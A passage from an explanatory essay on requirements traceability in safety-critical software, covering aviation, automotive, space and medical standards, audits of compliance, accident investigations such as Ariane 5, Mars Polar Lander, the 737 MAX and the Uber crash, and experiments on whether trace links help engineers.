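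Such checking takes a lot of engineers' time. The chapter describes a project to modernise the railway between London and Glasgow, which had about 500 satisfaction arguments. Between two and five engineers spent about three years maintaining them, or roughly three to seven working days per argument. According to the chapter, the greater confidence amply justified this work, but the chapter gives no count of the mistakes that the arguments caught. Other industries have also paid for the method. Praxis, the company that introduced satisfaction arguments on the railway project, developed a process based on them. Hall, who helped to develop it, lists aero engines, marine propulsion and banking systems among its uses.

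Components that each do their own job can still cause harm together. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car with an automatic handbrake that is meant to release when the driver wants to start. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning switches on and makes the engine speed up, and the handbrake releases although nobody has touched the pedal. An engineer working on the air conditioning could follow every trace link upward from it without coming across the handbrake.

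van Lamsweerde's reply is obstacle analysis. Engineers take an assumption, suppose that it is false, and look for events that could make it false. For the handbrake, they would ask what could speed up the engine other than the driver's foot, and the air conditioning would be an obvious answer. Seater (2009), in *Building Dependability Arguments for Software Intensive Systems*, goes in the other direction. He starts from a claim about the whole system, especially one that cuts across the division into components, and traces it down to evidence about individual components, such as automatic code analysis.

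With both replies, it is hard to know where to stop. Van Lamsweerde asks, for instance, whether the designers of a handbrake should also consider a robber who releases it. Oertel and Rettberg limit their method to functions and timing, and accept that it will miss a changed part that heats up its neighbours. Contracts don't remove the problem either. Bate and colleagues require a new safety analysis whenever engineers reuse a component in a different system, or a change introduces calls to operations that the original analysis didn't cover, because such calls may create new ways for a hazard to occur.

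### When nobody follows the link

Finally, the engineer who makes a change may never look at the constraint, the assumptions or the argument, even if all three are recorded and correct. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) proposes sending information from safety cases to people who will read it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. Safety specialists usually maintain it, while developers change the software it depends on. The paper cites an earlier study in which safety experts said they had "no effective mechanisms for managing change" in a safety case.

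Their example is a group of emergency-response drones that must stay out of restricted airspace. A safety requirement states that a drone flying autonomously shall fetch data on restricted airspace from an official system. The drone did this continuously in the old design, but in the new one it does so only when it plans a new flight path, which is more efficient.

This is a local optimisation, and the new design arguably still meets the requirement as written, since the drone fetches the data. But if the authorities close an area for a rescue helicopter ten minutes after the drone has planned its path, the drone won't receive the update. An engineer who compared the new code only with the requirement could easily approve it.

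Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore link the requirement to a fault in the fault tree, "Drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data", and the fault tree to the safety case. When a developer replaces the continuous check, the tool marks the affected parts of all three. It also prompts the developer for the reason for the change and the alternatives considered. A safety analyst then decides whether the drones are still safe. The paper doesn't include the analyst's verdict, and it reports no trial of the approach on a real project. Parts of the tool were still prototypes.

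Using trace links to flag the effects of a change produces a large number of warnings. In *Advanced Traceability*, when someone changes a high-level requirement, the tool marks everything below it as suspect. Some of those lower requirements also serve other high-level requirements, so the tool marks these too, along with everything below them. In the chapter's small example, the whole system is eventually marked as suspect. Most of the warnings may be unnecessary, but an engineer has to examine each one to find out. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's tool also displays every change, whether harmless or not. They leave it to future work, possibly with the help of AI, to pick out the changes that could affect safety.

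## What do safety standards require, and how closely do projects comply?

Aircraft, car and spacecraft manufacturers each have an industry standard that specifies which trace links they must keep. Some of the rules would stop an engineer from speeding up a function at the expense of the whole system, while others mostly produce evidence that a team followed its procedures.

### DO-178C: a chain from the system to the code

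RTCA, an American standards body, published the first edition of its aircraft software standard in 1982 and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) describe DO-178C as an update of the 1992 edition, DO-178B, not a rewrite. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, which has the strictest objectives, to Level E, which has none.

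At Levels A, B and C, a project must keep links between the following items, and engineers must be able to follow each link in both directions:

- system requirements assigned to the software, and high-level requirements
- high-level requirements and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- requirements and test cases, test cases and test procedures, and test procedures and results

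At Level D, where a malfunction would have only minor effects, the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements. Testers still check the finished program against its high-level requirements, but an engineer who changes a function may find no link from it to a requirement.

Deleting the 600-foot comparison from TCAS would break one of these links, because the low-level requirement for it would no longer trace to any code. A reviewer could spot the gap without knowing anything about crossing manoeuvres.

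A changed number breaks no links. When the engineer in the air traffic example lengthens the time step from ten seconds to a minute, the distance check still serves the same requirement as before. (That tool runs on the ground, so a sister standard, DO-278A, would apply to it, but Holloway and Graydon describe the two as very similar.)

### Derived requirements and the people who must see them

What happens to the longer time step therefore depends on whether anyone wrote down the ten seconds as a derived requirement. If someone did, the team had to give the reason for it and send it to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for FAA engineers who already know DO-178B, lists this wider distribution as a change, because DO-178B required developers to send derived requirements only to the safety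 assessment. The guide also tells FAA engineers to look for evidence that the systems engineers replied.

The rule makes sense because a software team often can't judge the effects of its design decisions. A programmer knows that one-minute steps save computing time, but may know nothing about how fast two airliners approach each other. Once the limit on the step is a recorded requirement, the programmer can't lengthen the step without contradicting it, and changing the requirement means sending the new figure to people who understand closing speeds.

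If nobody recognised the ten seconds as a requirement, it is just a constant in the code, and none of this happens.

A related item in DO-178B, which Johnson reproduces in *Software Development*, requires the design description to include the rationale for design decisions that trace to safety-related system requirements. This is close to what Leveson wants from an intent specification, but the requirement helps only if someone has already noticed that the decision affects safety.

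### Code that no requirement explains

DO-178C introduced the term "extraneous code" for any code that doesn't trace to a system or software requirement. Teams find much of it through structural coverage analysis, in which they run tests written from the requirements while a tool records which code runs.

Code that never ran has several possible explanations. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing. The code may be extraneous, in which case the team normally removes it. Or it may be deactivated code, which the company included on purpose for another configuration, such as a different aircraft. (According to the FAA, some developers working under DO-178B had checked only the mechanism that keeps deactivated code switched off. DO-178C makes clear that the code itself must comply too.)

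The rule can expose a local optimisation that adds code. Suppose the engineer leaves the time step alone but caches the result of the distance check for each pair of aircraft and reuses it for a minute. No requirement mentions this, and the tests check each pair only once, so the lines that reuse a cached result never run. Coverage analysis flags those lines, and someone has to justify giving a controller a result that is a minute old.

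But lengthening the time step adds no code, and deleting the 600-foot comparison takes some away. Coverage can be perfect in both cases.

### Reviewing every change

DO-178C requires the team to assess how every software change affects the system requirements, report any effect to the systems engineers, and deal with their response. This applies even when no link is broken and no line of code is unused, so someone would have to ask what a one-minute step does to the separation rule. But an assessor who doesn't know why the step was ten seconds could easily conclude that the change has no effect on the system requirements, and then the systems engineers would never hear of it.

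Much of the remaining tracing records whether the team followed its process. Links from test procedures to results show that the team ran its tests, but they would not have revealed the problem in the air traffic example, because the slow-traffic tests would all have passed. Quality assurance staff must confirm that the project's plans comply with DO-178C. They may record this in a detailed matrix, but the FAA's guide also accepts a statement that they did the review. If there is only a statement, the FAA engineer should check a sample.

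Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observe that it relies on the system requirements and a separate safety process. If those requirements omit a constraint, a software team can comply with every rule in the standard and still build something unsafe. Holloway and Graydon also found it hard to discern the standard's "warrants", the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. A bare trace link similarly leaves out the reasoning that connects the two items it links.

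### Cars, spacecraft and medical devices

ISO 26262, the standard for cars (current edition 2018), concentrates on safety requirements. Engineers first work out what could happen if a car function goes wrong, and write a safety goal for each serious hazard. They then refine the goals, level by level, into safety requirements for hardware and software. Each requirement must link to its source on the level above, to the requirements or design below it, and to the plan for verifying it.

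In the self-driving car, the half-second limit on perception would be such a requirement, and the engineer who adds the filter could trace that limit up to the need to stop in time. The company must also analyse how a change could affect safety before making it. A function with no safety requirement, perhaps the air conditioning, needs no such links.

The automotive supply chain makes traceability harder. The Eclipse Foundation's *Traceability Management Using Eclipse Capra for Safety and Security Assessments* points out that different suppliers build a car's systems and the carmaker integrates them, so the trail from hazard to verification has to cross company boundaries.

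NASA's traceability rule depends on the class of software. Class A is for crewed spacecraft, Class D for basic science and engineering, and Class F for business computing.

| Two-way link | Classes A, B, C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements and software requirements | X | | X |
| Software requirements and system hazards | X | X | |
| Software requirements and design components | X | | |
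| Design components and code | X | | |
| Software requirements and verification | X | X | X |
| Software requirements and recorded defects | X | X | X |

NASA added the row on hazards in revision C of its software rules (the handbook now cites revision D). A Class D project must link its requirements to hazards but doesn't have to link them to code, so a programmer can't count on being able to trace a function to the hazard it helps prevent. NASA also advises engineers to trace a design back to the hazard analysis if the design introduces a hazard. This serves much the same purpose as sending a derived requirement to the safety assessment.

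For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more documentation when a software flaw could cause serious injury or death, according to the DiMe Society, a digital medicine organisation.

### What the audits found

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for FDA review. It found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety in good time.

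According to *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam et al., 2015), all 10 manufacturers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked whole paths, as when a company links nothing in its hazard analysis to its tests. Others had gaps in existing paths, or redundant links. There were also problems of granularity, as when a link joins a whole chapter of requirements to a whole module of code. These defects made it very difficult to understand why individual links were there.

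The same report summarises a 2014 study by Rempel and colleagues of seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries. They modelled the links prescribed by each industry's guideline (ISO 26262, DO-178B, the FDA's guidance and a European space standard), then compared each model with the links in the project. None of the projects fully conformed, and the defects were similar to those in the FDA submissions.

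Even if the seven projects were a random sample, finding that none conformed fully would still be consistent with up to about a third of all projects doing so, at the usual 95% confidence level. Full conformance is also a strict test, since a project with 1,000 links, each 99.9% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right. The missing paths are more worrying than occasional errors, because they mean that a team never connected two kinds of document that the guideline says should be linked.

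Newer evidence is less systematic. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports that FDA officials still often see undocumented software changes, although they consider the vast majority of firms largely compliant. In RAPS's *MedCon*, a report on inspections under the FDA's new quality rules, an official complains that companies' records of their risk controls are often vague or missing. Neither report includes a count of trace links, but an undocumented change is about the worst case for upward tracing because a reviewer can't check a change that nobody has reported.

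It is unclear how much harm the missing links do. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what "work" means. Perhaps tests and reviews make up for the missing links, or perhaps the links that matter most are usually there. The two audits measured compliance, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

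### Do regulators prescribe too many links?

Jane Cleland-Huang, a traceability researcher who co-authored both studies, thinks regulators are partly to blame. In a 2015 talk, she argued that they tend to prescribe links between almost every pair of document types, with only weak reasons for each. (Ten document types make 45 pairs.) Developers who don't see the point deliver only some of the links, and they keep doing so because regulators tend to accept it. She added that teams often build the links late, mainly to show compliance.

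This leaves developers to choose which links to skip. They may well skip the ones that take the most thought, and linking a function to a hazard takes more thought than linking a test to its result.

The criticism applies to some rules more than others. DO-178C prescribes a chain in which most items need links only to the items next to them, and the reason for linking code to a requirement is clear.

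There is also a good case for tracing everything. *The Role of Requirements Traceability in System Development* explains that some regulators made tracing mandatory because past projects had often missed requirements or the effects of changes, and because small changes can create significant safety problems. If a small change anywhere can be dangerous, it is risky to decide in advance which functions need links. NASA adds that unnecessary features make software more complex and add places where it can fail, which is a reason to look for orphans everywhere.

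Paul Jones, who worked at the FDA for 25 years and co-authored the study of the 10 submissions, says in the interview *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance* that traceability was essential to his confidence in a submission as a reviewer. His current employer, a medical software company, published the interview.

Requiring a link for every function also means that someone has to explain any that are missing. If only hazardous functions have links, an engineer who finds a function without one can't tell whether it is harmless or nobody has analysed it.

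But this works only when the links are nearly complete. In projects like those audited, a missing link may just mean that somebody forgot to record it, so the engineer learns little from it. A smaller set of links that the team keeps up to date could be more useful than a large set with many missing.

Cleland-Huang cautiously proposed concentrating on links between hazards, claims and the evidence for those claims. For the air traffic tool, the hazard is that two aircraft come too close. One claim would be that no conflict can go undetected between two checks, and the evidence would be a calculation for aircraft closing at 900 knots with ten-second steps. An engineer who lengthens the step can then see that the calculation no longer applies. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later developed this idea in their tool for the emergency-response drones.

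Her approach would protect the time step only if the safety analysts had considered that conflicts could be missed between checks. If they hadn't, there would be no claim to link to, and under a selective scheme the function might have no other link. The derived requirement rule in DO-178C has an advantage because it also covers design decisions that nobody yet considers dangerous.

DO-178C already leaves some room for her approach. A company that wants to use an alternative method may justify it with an assurance case, the more general form of a safety case. The FAA's guide warns its engineers that they will generally need help from technical specialists to evaluate one. Regulators can count missing links much more easily than they can judge an argument, so fewer links could mean more work for reviewers.

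*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes a "Big Freeze", in which assessment and certification cost so much that a certified product becomes difficult to change. The freeze prevents harmful local optimisations, but it also delays repairs and safety improvements.

People who favour fewer links disagree on which to keep. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on a failed research project at a large company, also advises companies to be selective, but it singles out the links between requirements and test cases. Those links would help the air traffic team find the tests to rerun after changing the time step, but wouldn't help it notice that all of those tests use slow traffic.

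## Would better traces have prevented known accidents?

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure to the decisions that led to it. In four well-documented failures, those decisions include an attempt to improve one part of the system, as judged by a local measure. None of the investigators set out to test traceability, so any conclusion about whether a trace would have helped is an inference from their findings.

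### Ariane 5: three unprotected variables

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Its two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movements, ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of this software converted floating-point numbers into integers, which have a fixed maximum. If a value was too large, the conversion caused an error and the unit's computer shut down. Programmers can protect a conversion against this, but the protection takes processor time, and the project had set a workload target of 80% for the computer. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed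 the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

A variable related to horizontal velocity stayed within its limit only on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down, followed a twentieth of a second later by the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swerved to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

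The local aim was to save processor time, and the constraint was that guidance must keep working in flight. The Board found nothing in the source code explaining why the three variables were left unprotected. The reason was recorded in the project's documents, but there were so many of them that it was "essentially obscured" from outside reviewers.

With a link from the conversion to this reason, an engineer preparing the software for Ariane 5 could have found the assumption and questioned it. However, nobody had fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off, so the link would have led to a weak argument. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the engineer would have had to look elsewhere for figures to check the assumption against.

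The supplier could have tested the unit on the ground with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. Nobody did so, mainly because the specification didn't include the Ariane 5 trajectory. This weakens the objection that a good test would catch the same mistakes as a trace, because engineers derive many of their tests from requirements, and a gap in the requirements can leave a gap in the tests too.

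Upward tracing might also have led to a simpler solution. The error occurred in a function that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it, so an engineer tracing the function upward would have found a requirement that applied only to the older rocket. Switching the function off at lift-off would have prevented the failure. (It would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.)

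But the project had kept the function for "commonality" with Ariane 4. The Board presumed this was because people were reluctant to change software that worked. They might have made the same choice even with a perfect trace.

The Board praises the programme in its foreword for the "completeness and traceability of documents", but its recommendations are more demanding. It asks the project to give justification documents as much attention as code, and reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody has done a verification.

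### Mars Polar Lander: a sentence that never reached the software

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing or the lander might tip over.

The system requirements for Mars Polar Lander called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, "to keep processor demand constant", because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on earlier missions. The next sentence prohibited any use of the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that the project later changed to 40. After the lander was lost, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set up a Special Review Board to investigate. The board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, explains that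 the software requirements included the early sensor readings but omitted the ban on using them early.

The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely indicate touchdown for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as touchdown. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always register as touchdown, and one lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes would.

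The software stored the touchdown result and never cleared it. At 40 metres it checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, but the jolt was over by then and every sensor passed. Because the sensor appeared healthy, the software would then have accepted the stored touchdown result and shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers fixed the fault for the next lander by adding one line of code that resets the stored result at each reading.

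A traceability matrix might have revealed the missing ban, depending on how finely the engineers linked the requirements. One numbered system requirement covered the reading rate, the early start and the ban. A matrix that linked this number to the software requirement for reading the sensors would have looked complete even though the ban was missing.

A programmer who followed the link upward and read the whole requirement would have seen the ban. Even then, the code could have seemed to comply, since it never shut down the engines before 40 metres. The requirement gave a reason for the early start but not for the ban, and it didn't mention the failed sensors and false signals that the ban was meant to protect against. A note that the legs might trigger the sensors when they unfolded would have given the programmer a good chance of realising that a stored reading was as dangerous as a fresh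 one.

Some engineers had the information for such a note. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. The JPL Special Review Board suspected that even telling the systems engineer might not have helped, because they might have thought the 40-metre rule had already solved the problem.

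The team had another chance to catch the fault in June 1998, when it unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly, so the test didn't reveal the fault. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. The fault was discovered only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander accidentally pressed the touchdown button too early.

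Of the four failures, this one is the closest to a pure case of a missing trace link. As with Ariane 5, the missing requirement also contributed to missing tests, because the unit tests covered only the stated software requirements.

It is also the case with the least certain cause. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody knows whether the engines shut down early. The Board considered an early shutdown likely if the lander was still working at that point. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the landing design.

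### Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment two revisions behind

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing originally wanted it so that the aircraft would meet the handling rules in tight turns at high speed. In flight tests, the aircraft also had unacceptable stall characteristics at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct these.

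MCAS relied on a measurement of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and one wrong measurement could set it off. It activated in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

The local aim was acceptable handling near a stall, which is itself a matter of safety. The constraint was that pilots must be able to keep control if MCAS activates by mistake. The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the sequence of revisions:

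| Revision of the MCAS requirements | What it covered | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | High speed only | Yes |
| D | Low-speed values added | None found |
| E | The certified version | None found |

Boeing had judged high speed the critical case and concluded that the safety assessment did not need updating. The team's chairman wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

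The safety case for MCAS depended heavily on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome. In eight seconds it would move about 2.2 degrees. Boeing also assumed that the crew would undo each erroneous activation before the next one, and therefore that several activations would be no worse than one.

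The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance that the four-second figure came from. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when expecting the event. A faulty angle-of-attack measurement also sets off other warnings, which could distract a crew from noticing the stabiliser. In both accidents, the crews don't appear to have responded as Boeing had assumed.

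An engineer adding the low-speed values would have had trouble finding these assumptions. Boeing recorded them in "coordination sheets", separate from its requirements database. The reviewers saw no obvious process for checking that the assumptions remained valid, and they found that not all requirements were traceable. If Boeing had linked the values to the assumptions, the engineer could at least have seen that the change relied on a four-second response. Under Navarro and colleagues' rule for safety constraints, the change would also have triggered a new analysis.

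Still, Boeing did consider whether the low-speed values called for a new safety assessment, and wrongly concluded that they didn't. A link to the old assessment wouldn't have corrected the belief that high speed was the worst case. The reviewers also reported a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments documented a finished design instead of shaping it. Links added to such an assessment would have come too late to influence the design.

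Better traces might have helped the FAA more than Boeing. The description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, and Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans to include its extension to low speeds. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the FAA could have traced the low-speed values to the assumptions about the crew, it would have had a reason to get more involved.

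### The Uber crash: one second without braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It discarded her previous positions at each change, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

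Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the second began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

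A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the suppression would have achieved little unless Uber had also changed its braking limits or the software had recognised the danger sooner. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking could have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had reached full force at once, which real brakes can't do. Uber's software also limited how hard the car could brake and how abruptly braking could start. Braking within these limits for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

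Uber didn't need a trace to know why the suppression existed, because it had accepted the delay on the assumption that an attentive operator would intervene. The operator in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

Links to that assumption might have helped when Uber made two other changes. It cut the crew to one operator per car, and it switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. Both changes made the car depend more on one person's attention. If the suppression, the operator and the Volvo's emergency braking had all been linked to the same constraint, an engineer switching off the braking could have seen how little protection was left. It is less clear that Uber would have acted on this, since it knew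 it was relying on the operator.

The software also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally encountered such pedestrians and were trained for it. But an engineer tracing the software back to its requirements would not have found this hazard, because nobody had added it to them from the operator training.

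After the crash, Uber gradually removed the suppression, started keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and added handling for jaywalkers. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that Uber could have avoided switching it off.

### Missing links, deliberate choices and overlooked hazards

Most of the four failures combine several kinds of mistake, and traces don't help equally with all of them.

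| | Missing link or reason | Deliberate choice | Hazard not properly analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Reason for unprotected variables absent from code | Unneeded function kept; trajectory left out of requirements | Size of the velocity variable after lift-off |
| Mars Polar Lander | Ban on early use of sensor data absent from software requirements | None identified | Effect of false touchdown signals on the software |
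| 737 MAX | Crew assumptions stored apart from requirements | Safety assessment not updated for low speeds | One faulty sensor combined with MCAS |
| Uber | None identified by the NTSB | Braking suppressed; Volvo's brakes switched off | Pedestrians away from crosswalks |

The case for traceability is strongest for the Mars Polar Lander, fairly strong for Ariane 5, and weak for the Uber crash. For the 737 MAX, it depends on whether people at Boeing or the FAA would have drawn the right conclusion from the link.

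A trace link can at least let people outside a group see the choices it made deliberately. This matters most for Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, where external reviewers and the regulator didn't see the decisions clearly. An overlooked hazard can't be traced until a hazard analysis identifies it.

The engineers also had defensible reasons for their choices. A steady processor load makes a spacecraft more dependable, and a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can itself cause a crash. A trace that showed only the broken constraint would have given them one side of the trade-off, as with the alert threshold in TCAS.

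### Four failures and no control group

All four projects had gaps in their records or their analysis, but gaps were also the norm in the audited projects. If 90% of all safety-critical projects had serious gaps, and the gaps had no effect on accidents, the chance of finding gaps in all four would still be about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). To learn whether gaps make accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare the failures with similar projects that succeeded.

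Hindsight makes the right link look easier to find than it was. The JPL Special Review Board wrote that "in hindsight" it would have been better not to read the touchdown sensors before 40 metres. At the time, reading them earlier was sensible, given the lessons of previous missions. Investigators also know which function failed, and can follow a single path back from it. An engineer reviewing Ariane 5's software before the launch would have had to single out the decision to leave one variable unprotected, when nearly all of the many other decisions were harmless.

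Investigators also have to choose which causes to emphasise. The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, objects that these factors omit the driving software, including its deliberate one-second delay, although the NTSB does criticise the software's design in its separate list of findings. For the Mars Polar Lander, lack of money may have mattered as much as any missing sentence in the requirements. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported an estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. A better-funded team might have written better requirements, but it might also have just repeated the leg test.

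The largest gap in this evidence is that it omits any accidents that traces prevented. If an engineer follows a link, finds a constraint and abandons a dangerous change, there is no accident to investigate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that in a programme of that size, reviewers successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", but it did not say how many of these they found by following a trace.

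## Do engineers make better changes when they have traces?

Unlike accident reports, experiments can compare people who have trace links with a control group who don't. Researchers have run several, mostly with ordinary programming tasks such as fixing a bug or working out which code a new feature would affect.

### Finding the right code

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on their understanding of the problem than on their programming skill.

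Antony, whose employer sells traceability tools, describes the set-up in more detail in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*. The two projects were GanttProject, a scheduling program, and iTrust, a web application for medical records, with four tasks for each. The GanttProject tasks came from real bug reports, and the iTrust tasks came from differences between older and newer descriptions of what the system should do. When participants had links, they saw them in a separate window, and clicking one opened the right file with the relevant code highlighted.

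The participants completed 461 tasks, taking an average of 889 seconds without links and 678 seconds with them, or 24% less. The share of correct solutions was 50% without links and 74% with them. Papers on traceability often cite this relative increase as "50% more correct solutions".

Engineers with traces saved three and a half minutes per task, so about 17 such tasks would make up for an hour spent maintaining links. The additional correct solutions are probably worth more than the time saved, especially in medical software.

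However, a solution counted as correct if it resolved the bug or achieved the desired outcome, so a participant could break something elsewhere in the system and still be marked correct. Nobody ran the sketched solutions, so such a side effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The links also mostly helped people find the place to change, not what the change might violate. One participant liked that the links "prevented me from wasting my time with understanding irrelevant code". This is useful for fixing a bug, but an engineer who wants to speed up the distance check in the air traffic tool needs to look beyond that function. Links that only highlight the right loop would help the engineer find the time step sooner, and perhaps lengthen it sooner, without showing what that might violate. Another participant found some of the links confusing and asked for comments on them, which is weak evidence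 in favour of recording the rationale.

### Working out what a change affects

Change impact analysis is closer to what an engineer needs to protect a constraint. Javed and Zdun (2014), in *The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis*, tested it on 107 students of a software architecture course in Vienna. In the first experiment, 51 students analysed UltraESB, and in the second, 56 analysed the larger PetalsESB. Both are enterprise service buses, which pass messages between a company's other programs.

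Each student had 90 minutes to answer seven questions, such as which parts of the system a change in message interception would affect. Everyone had the source code and three pages of documentation. A randomly chosen half also had a list linking each component in the architecture to the code that implements it. The graders didn't know which students had the list.

Javed and Zdun measured recall, the share of affected parts that a student found, and precision, the share of the parts a student named that were affected.

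| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| UltraESB, recall | 39% | 63% |
| UltraESB, precision | 54% | 69% |
| PetalsESB, recall | 29% | 59% |
| PetalsESB, precision | 33% | 64% |

All four differences are statistically significant, although the difference in precision on UltraESB is only barely so (p = 0.034). The effects are large, considering that a list of hyperlinks produced them.

The links may have given away part of the answer, because the correct answers were lists of components and code classes, and the links listed which classes belonged to which component. Javed and Zdun considered whether their questions favoured the students with links, and thought they had covered enough different kinds of change to avoid this. Any such advantage may not matter much in practice, because links are recorded so that part of the analysis is already done. But any comparison should then include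 the effort of producing the links.

The students with links still missed 37% of the affected parts in UltraESB and 41% in PetalsESB. For a safety constraint, these misses matter more than the false alarms, because an engineer who overlooks an affected part may release a dangerous change, whereas a false alarm only wastes some time.

*On the Effects of Traceability Links in Differently Sized Software Systems* (Javed and Zdun, 2015), by the same researchers, concludes that traceability is more important in larger systems. PetalsESB is more than twice the size of UltraESB, and only students without links gave significantly worse answers on the larger system. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the 2014 results, which appear to come from the same experiments, the combined score for recall and precision is lower on the larger system by 0.14 for students without links and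 by 0.10 for students with them. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

### Checking a design against a safety requirement

*Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the claim about constraints. It concerns safety inspectors, who must decide whether a design satisfies its safety requirements. The designs are large sets of diagrams in SysML, a modelling language for systems engineers, and most of what an inspector sees is irrelevant to the requirement being checked.

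The researchers therefore link each safety requirement to the parts of the design that serve it. A program uses these links to extract a "slice", a smaller design with only the relevant parts and enough context to understand them. For the self-driving car, a slice would ideally show the delays of perception, planning and brakes together, so an inspector could add them up and see that the filter leaves too little time to stop.

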